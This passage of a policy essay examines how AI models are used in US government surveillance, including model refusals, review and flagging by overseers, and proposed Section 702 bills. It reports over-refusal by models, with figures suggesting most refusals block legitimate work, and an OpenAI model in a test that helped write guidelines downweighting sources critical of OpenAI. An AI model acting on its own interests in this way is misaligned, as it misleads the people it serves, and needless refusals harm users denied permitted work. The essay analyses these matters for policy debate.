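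**One objection is that private companies shouldn't set public policy.** The Pentagon raised it against Anthropic, and Hall thinks it has force. A request to improve "citizen engagement scoring" could serve ordinary administration or repression, depending on context the model doesn't have. Companies also have interests of their own. In one of Hall's tests, an OpenAI model helped write guidelines that gave less weight to sources critical of OpenAI, though it added a warning about viewpoint discrimination.

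But a company can't avoid the choice, because training a model to help with every surveillance task also decides how people may use it. Congress could reduce the companies' power by specifying what government models must refuse. Until it does, the objection is strong when a company blocks lawful work, such as monitoring a suspect under a warrant, but weak when a model refuses an illegal order, which elected officials have no authority to give.

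**Refusals can block legitimate work.** Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, citing Semafor, reports that Anthropic's restrictions had caused problems for the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Even an accurate model would often refuse legitimate tasks, though the agencies' frustration doesn't show that all the work blocked in these cases was legitimate.

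Suppose an agency gives a model a million tasks a year, and 1,000 of them are improper. The model refuses 95% of the improper tasks and 1% of the others. It refuses 950 improper tasks and 9,990 proper ones, so only about 9% of its refusals are correct. Staff would soon ask for a different model because most of the refusals they encountered would be mistaken.

Refusals can also protect governments that restrict criticism. For *An Export We Don't Want* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, asked models for political criticism of governments. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict such speech and 14% of requests about countries that don't.

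*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when the rules are unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. A model trained this way might refuse to help a dissident avoid surveillance while helping an official who claims to be enforcing the law. Developers can reduce such errors by testing for wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers, but the tests would need to use realistic government tasks.

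**The agency can use another model.** Google's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, ended in 2019 after employees protested, but the program continued. An agency could also choose an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and retrain it on its own computers to refuse less.

Switching still takes time and may require approval from people who would ask why. The replacement may also be less capable. If Congress adopted the rule O'Keefe and colleagues propose, agencies could not avoid it by changing suppliers, because it would apply to every model in certain government roles.

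Trained refusals are therefore more useful against a single official than against an agency whose leaders support the project. An official who wants a list of a rival's supporters may have access to only one model and be unable to retrain it. An agency's leaders can order a replacement, so refusals offer less protection against the small groups that Davidson and colleagues worry about.

### Alternatives to a flat refusal

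Before listing protest organizers, the model could prompt the official for a warrant number or another legal basis and record the answer. If the official lied, the record would be evidence for an inspector general. But giving a legal basis could easily become a formality, as happened when the FBI let agents choose a reason for their searches from a menu.

**The model could narrow the task.** In the bomb investigation, it could search only for people who had discussed the attack. For an agency planning for crowds, it could provide the expected attendance in each city without names. It would have to state what it had left out, because an analyst who mistook a partial list for a complete one might miss a suspect. Narrowing can't make an improper purpose acceptable, and Anthropic's policy permits aggregated or anonymized analysis only if it doesn't serve a forbidden purpose.

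The model could pause and send the request to an overseer who can check the warrant and the rest of the case. The AI company wouldn't need to see any classified material. In the example with a million tasks, reviewing all 10,940 refusals for ten minutes each would take about 1,800 hours, or less than one work-year. Most of the requests would turn out to be proper, and the analysts could then continue.

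If requests for review went to the lawyers who had approved a project, they would probably approve it again. An inspector general would be more independent, but staff might hesitate to ask a model honest questions if it could report them. Urgent cases would need a reviewer available at any hour.

A sensible arrangement would have the model refuse outright only in a few clear cases, such as a request to list a president's critics when nobody suspects a crime. In uncertain cases, the model could ask what legal authority covers the request, narrow the task where possible and flag any remaining doubts to the overseer. The overseer would also need to test the flagging system from time to time with fake improper requests, because an agency could disconnect it and the lack of alerts would look like good behavior.

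## Proposed changes to the law

Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2026 to rewrite the rules on surveillance data, but none of the reforms described here had become law by early December. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January will expire and would have to be reintroduced.

The broadest proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026). It would renew Section 702 until April 2030 but require officials to get a warrant to read Americans' messages. Ron Wyden introduced it on March 12 with fellow Democrat Elizabeth Warren and Republicans Mike Lee and Cynthia Lummis, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026) has the same purpose.

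### A warrant to read the results

Congress came close to adopting a warrant requirement in April 2024. The House rejected one on a tied vote, 212 to 212, and the Senate then voted down a narrower version, 42 to 50.

Under the Wyden-Lee bill, an FBI agent could still search for the Ohio freight broker's email address without a warrant and see metadata, such as how often she had written to Dubai. To read the emails, the agent would need a criminal warrant or a FISA order covering her. The bill makes exceptions for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, searches she consents to, and defense against cyberattacks.

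The rule protects Americans everywhere and anyone else in the United States, including the foreign student in Ohio whom OpenAI's contract leaves out. It does not protect foreigners abroad. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* makes the same point about the warrant that civil society groups requested in November.

The bill also covers the FBI's filter tools by defining a query to include retrieving information from a "subset" of the data, however the agency created that subset. Clicking on the broker's name in a list of the Dubai agent's contacts would therefore count as a query. Agencies would have to attribute automated searches to the employee who caused them. If an AI agent found the broker's address and then searched for it, the analyst who set the task would be responsible, and reading the results would require a warrant.

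The bill would also extend the limits on using Section 702 information in criminal cases to civil and administrative ones, according to *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), a summary from Senator Lee's office. That would help a permanent resident whom the government was trying to deport because of a model's inference.

The bill's five-year deletion rule is easier to get around. It covers messages that someone has evaluated and that are "not specifically known to contain foreign intelligence information". A model that labeled the broker's complaints as foreign intelligence could exempt them from the rule, unless somebody checked the labels.

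### Questions that name nobody

The Wyden-Lee bill would require a warrant for a search if the analyst uses a term associated with someone the bill protects, or has "a significant purpose of retrieving information" about such a person.

The second test makes the bill stronger than a rule triggered only by a typed name. If an analyst asks a model which Americans are helping the missile network, the purpose is obvious. But a question about who arranges the network's freight contains no American's name, and the analyst may have no American in mind. In that case, neither test would require a warrant, even if the answer named the broker and summarized her emails.

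Purpose is also hard to audit. An analyst who wanted information about Americans could ask the same question about freight, and the log would look the same. If the analyst kept asking once the broker's name had come up, the claim to be interested only in freight would become less believable, but an auditor would have to notice the pattern.

Wyden introduced a second bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4738* (2026), on June 10, two days before Section 702 lapsed. It had no cosponsors at introduction and went to the Intelligence Committee. It defines a query as the use of "any technique, whether manual or automated, to detect or retrieve information", so a search can count as a query even if it uses no search terms. A person reading messages that a search has already retrieved is not making a new query.

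This wording would probably cover a model that scores every message in advance, which the FISA Court treats as processing. It might also cover routine sorting. Each query needs a written statement of facts, so an agency might write one standing justification for everything its software does. The bill still requires a record of "each term used", which would be empty for a technique that uses no search terms.

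But S. 4738 keeps nearly the same two tests for when a warrant is required, so the question about freight would not need one under this bill either. The bill would also delete the part of current law that contains the special approval rules for FBI searches on politicians and journalists. A warrant would protect them better than those rules do, but only for searches that met one of the tests.

Both bills restrict access to "communications content" and to information that police would need a warrant to demand. A summary of the broker's emails probably counts as content, but a score of 0.93 beside her name might not, even if a model calculated it from every email she sent.

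### A rule based on what the search finds

Congress could instead make the protection depend on the answer. In plain words, such a rule might say:

1. If a search or a model picks out information about an American, or anyone in the United States, the system hides it, whatever the question was. This includes summaries and scores.
2. An analyst can see one hidden item, with the name masked, after recording why it is needed to understand foreign intelligence. Getting the name takes a separate request.
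3. Searching for more of that person's messages, or having a model profile the person, requires a warrant or an exception like those in the Wyden-Lee bill.
4. If software acts on hidden information, for example by adding someone to a watchlist, the rule treats this as if an official had seen it.

Analysts could still read a foreign target's messages in order, without software choosing which ones to show. If they needed a warrant to do this whenever an American had written one of the messages, Section 702 would hardly function.

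| What the analyst does | Current rules | Wyden-Lee bill | S. 4738 | Rule based on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types the broker's email address | Written reason and approval inside the agency | Warrant to read the emails | Warrant to read the emails | Warrant to read the emails |
| Asks who arranges the network's freight | Foreign intelligence purpose | No warrant, unless finding Americans is a significant purpose | No warrant, unless finding Americans is a significant purpose | Her information stays hidden until the analyst records a reason |
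| Has a model score everyone, with the scores unseen | Processing, so the query rules don't apply | Probably not a query | Probably a query, with a recorded reason | No limit until someone sees a score or software acts on it |

The last row shows a weakness of a results rule. The rule would let an agency build a suspicion score for every American in the database, as long as the scores stayed hidden. Combining the rule with the definition in S. 4738 would at least make the agency record a reason for the scoring.

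Suppose 1,000 analysts each ask a model ten questions every working day, and one answer in ten contains something about an American. That makes 250,000 hidden items a year. If recording a reason for each takes five minutes, the rule would take about ten work-years of staff time annually, or roughly $1 million at $50 an hour. If one item in a hundred led to a warrant application, judges would receive 2,500 a year. Requiring a warrant for all 250,000 would be unworkable, since each of the FISA Court's 11 judges would have to decide about 90 applications every working day.

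The larger drawback is that analysts might miss an urgent threat. In 2009 the NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan when it intercepted an email from Najibullah Zazi urgently asking about explosives. Zazi lived near Denver and was planning to bomb the New York subway. If a model had found that email under a results rule, the analyst would at first have seen only a notice that an item about someone in the United States was hidden. A careful analyst would have opened it within minutes and used the emergency exception, but a tired one with forty hidden items might have left it until the next day. The system could reduce this risk by warning analysts when a hidden item mentions violence.

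To decide accurately who is American, the system would also have to compile more information about everyone's nationality, which is awkward for a privacy rule. And analysts might start pasting in the same reason each time.

### The case against a warrant

Investigators face another difficulty besides delay. At the start of a case, the FBI may not know whether the freight broker is a smuggler, a dupe or a possible witness. Her emails to Dubai don't amount to probable cause on their own. Asking for her consent would reveal that the government is watching the Dubai agent, and if she is a smuggler, she would warn him. The FBI could not search for and read the emails that could settle the question, even though they are already in the database.

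Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) replies that if the government has adequate reason to think an American is involved in a threat, it could likely show probable cause. That is plausible late in an investigation, but it doesn't help much in the broker's case, where the FBI wants to search because it lacks evidence. Supporters of a warrant requirement have to accept that investigators would lose some leads, as police do when they can't search a house on a hunch.

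The emergency exception is also narrow. It covers threats to life, but not a spy about to fly home with stolen missile designs. The Attorney General could authorize emergency surveillance under FISA and apply to the court afterwards, but only with probable cause.

Some of the best-known uses of these searches would still be allowed. In 2023 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told Congress that searches for Americans had helped the bureau find where Chinese hackers had broken into the network of a U.S. transportation hub. The FBI's very large batches of searches in early 2021 were also meant to find victims of hacking. Both would probably fit the exception for defensive cybersecurity. The Zazi case didn't depend on a search for an American, since the NSA found Zazi through the foreign target.

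As Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded in 2023 that agencies had not shown that these searches were nearly as valuable as Section 702 overall. Two of its five members dissented, including Beth Williams, the only member left in 2026. The government may have better examples that it can't publish without revealing its methods, but members of Congress can see classified evidence, and many remain unconvinced.

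Opponents of a warrant can also cite the Board's staff, who found in 2026 that the 2024 reforms were working. The FBI's high compliance rate is good evidence that prior approval has reduced careless searching. But it provides little evidence about filter tools, whose searches went unrecorded, or about language models. The rate also measures compliance with rules that don't require a judge's approval, whereas supporters of a warrant argue that the FBI shouldn't approve its own searches.

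### Renewing the law unchanged

H.R. 8035 would extend Section 702 without amending it, according to the Congressional Research Service. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB4082* (2026) lists other bills that would extend it, including S. 4344, for three years, and H.R. 8512, until April 2029. In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA's director asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would endanger people at home and troops abroad.

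There is also a civil liberties argument for this. An executive order might replace Section 702, and the freight broker could be better off under a flawed law with court supervision than under an order without it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, takes the opposite position in *The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026): "Warrant Requirement or Bust". The threat to let the program end gives reformers leverage. Wyden told Sledge in November that he had never felt so close to real reform.

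An unchanged renewal makes the most sense as a short extension while Congress negotiates. A three-year renewal without changes would keep the current definition of a query and let the agencies and a mostly secret court decide how the rules apply to language models. Just Security notes that Congress has not yet addressed the use of AI in the program.

### A ban on buying data

The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. A new version is part of the Wyden-Lee bill. LegiPlex also lists it with H.R. 7816, a separate House bill against warrantless surveillance.

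The new version would bar federal law enforcement agencies from buying personal data about Americans and people in the United States. A separate section of the Wyden-Lee bill would generally bar intelligence agencies from acquiring datasets about the same people without specific authority from Congress. The FBI could no longer avoid getting a warrant by buying records of the freight broker's movements from a data broker.

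Limits on what data an agency can obtain work equally well whether a human analyst or an AI model would analyze it, because they apply before the analysis begins. Huddleston favors one such limit, closing the data broker loophole, partly because it is technology-neutral and doesn't restrict AI development.

The proposal is weakest where a dataset mixes protected people's records with others. According to Senator Lee's office, an agency could still acquire such a dataset if it had first exhausted reasonable means of separating out the protected records. This is fairly simple for phone locations, since a seller can leave out every phone in Ohio, but much harder for a worldwide database of internet traffic. Better models could identify more of the Americans in that database, which would make the duty to exclude them stricter over time, but an agency would have to analyze the data to find them.

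The bill would also apply its warrant rule to foreign intelligence data that agencies obtained outside FISA, which should include much of the data they have already bought. After *Chatrie*, police need a warrant to demand someone's phone location history, so under the bill an analyst who searched using the broker's details would need a warrant to see her location history. The search for an unknown courier would again need no warrant, because it names nobody and isn't aimed at Americans.

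Agencies would lose some leads on foreign couriers and spies. The bill lets the Attorney General delay any provision for up to a year if agencies need time to build systems or train staff.

### Disclosing and testing the models

The public doesn't know which AI systems, if any, can read raw FISA data. Adam Schiff introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 4402* (2026) on April 27 to find out. Within 120 days, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence would have to report on every AI system with access to "unminimized" information, meaning data to which agencies have not yet applied the minimization rules. For each system, the report would cover:

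- who developed it, and what data they trained it on
- when it got access, and what else it draws on
- how the agency tests it and has people review its work
- whether the FISA Court has ruled on its use

The report would go to the intelligence and judiciary committees and to the presiding judges of the FISA Court and its appeals court, with an unclassified version online. Before giving another AI system access, officials would have to notify the same people and explain why its use was legal. Schiff's bill went to the Judiciary Committee. PolicyRisk's *S4402* listed no cosponsors or votes for it when last updated in June.

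The bill uses a broad definition of AI from a 2020 law, so an agency would find it harder to deny using AI by counting only language models as AI. Officials may object that naming a system could help adversaries evade it, for instance by writing messages to mislead it. Those details could go in the classified version.

Disclosure would still work when a model did the searching, but it wouldn't prevent officials from notifying Congress and switching the system on the same day. The bill doesn't specify whether a new version of an approved model counts as a new system, even though companies replace their models every few months. It also leaves out Executive Order 12333 and purchased data.

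Just Security proposes that Congress go further and require proof that the minimization and query rules still work when models are in use. Under Schiff's bill, agencies would describe how they test their systems but would not have to report the results. Congress could make the FISA Court's yearly approval depend on those results. If an agency planted the emails of 300 invented Americans in a test database, and no analyst learned any of their names without following the rules, the court could be 95% confident that the failure rate for similar cases was below about 1%.

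Even that rate could expose many people in a large database, and an agency could tune its system to pass the test. The court would need an outside expert to design the test and change it each year. This is the only one of these proposals that would show whether the existing rules still protect anyone, and nobody appears to have put it into a bill.

### The 2027 defense bill

Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reported in July that the House had approved its $1.15 trillion version of the annual defense bill, mostly along party lines. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether the final text would renew Section 702.

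An amendment that the U.S. House of Representatives posted in June under the name of Representative Valerie Foushee would stop the Pentagon from spending money on AI for "domestic surveillance activities that would require a warrant" under the Fourth Amendment. It is unclear whether the House adopted it.

Read literally, the amendment would bar the Pentagon from using AI in surveillance that requires a warrant, even when it has one, but would allow AI in all surveillance that doesn't. Under the FISA Court's rulings, searching Section 702 data for information about the freight broker doesn't require a warrant. The Pentagon also maintains that it can buy location data without one, so it could argue that the amendment lets it use AI to profile every phone owner in Ohio.
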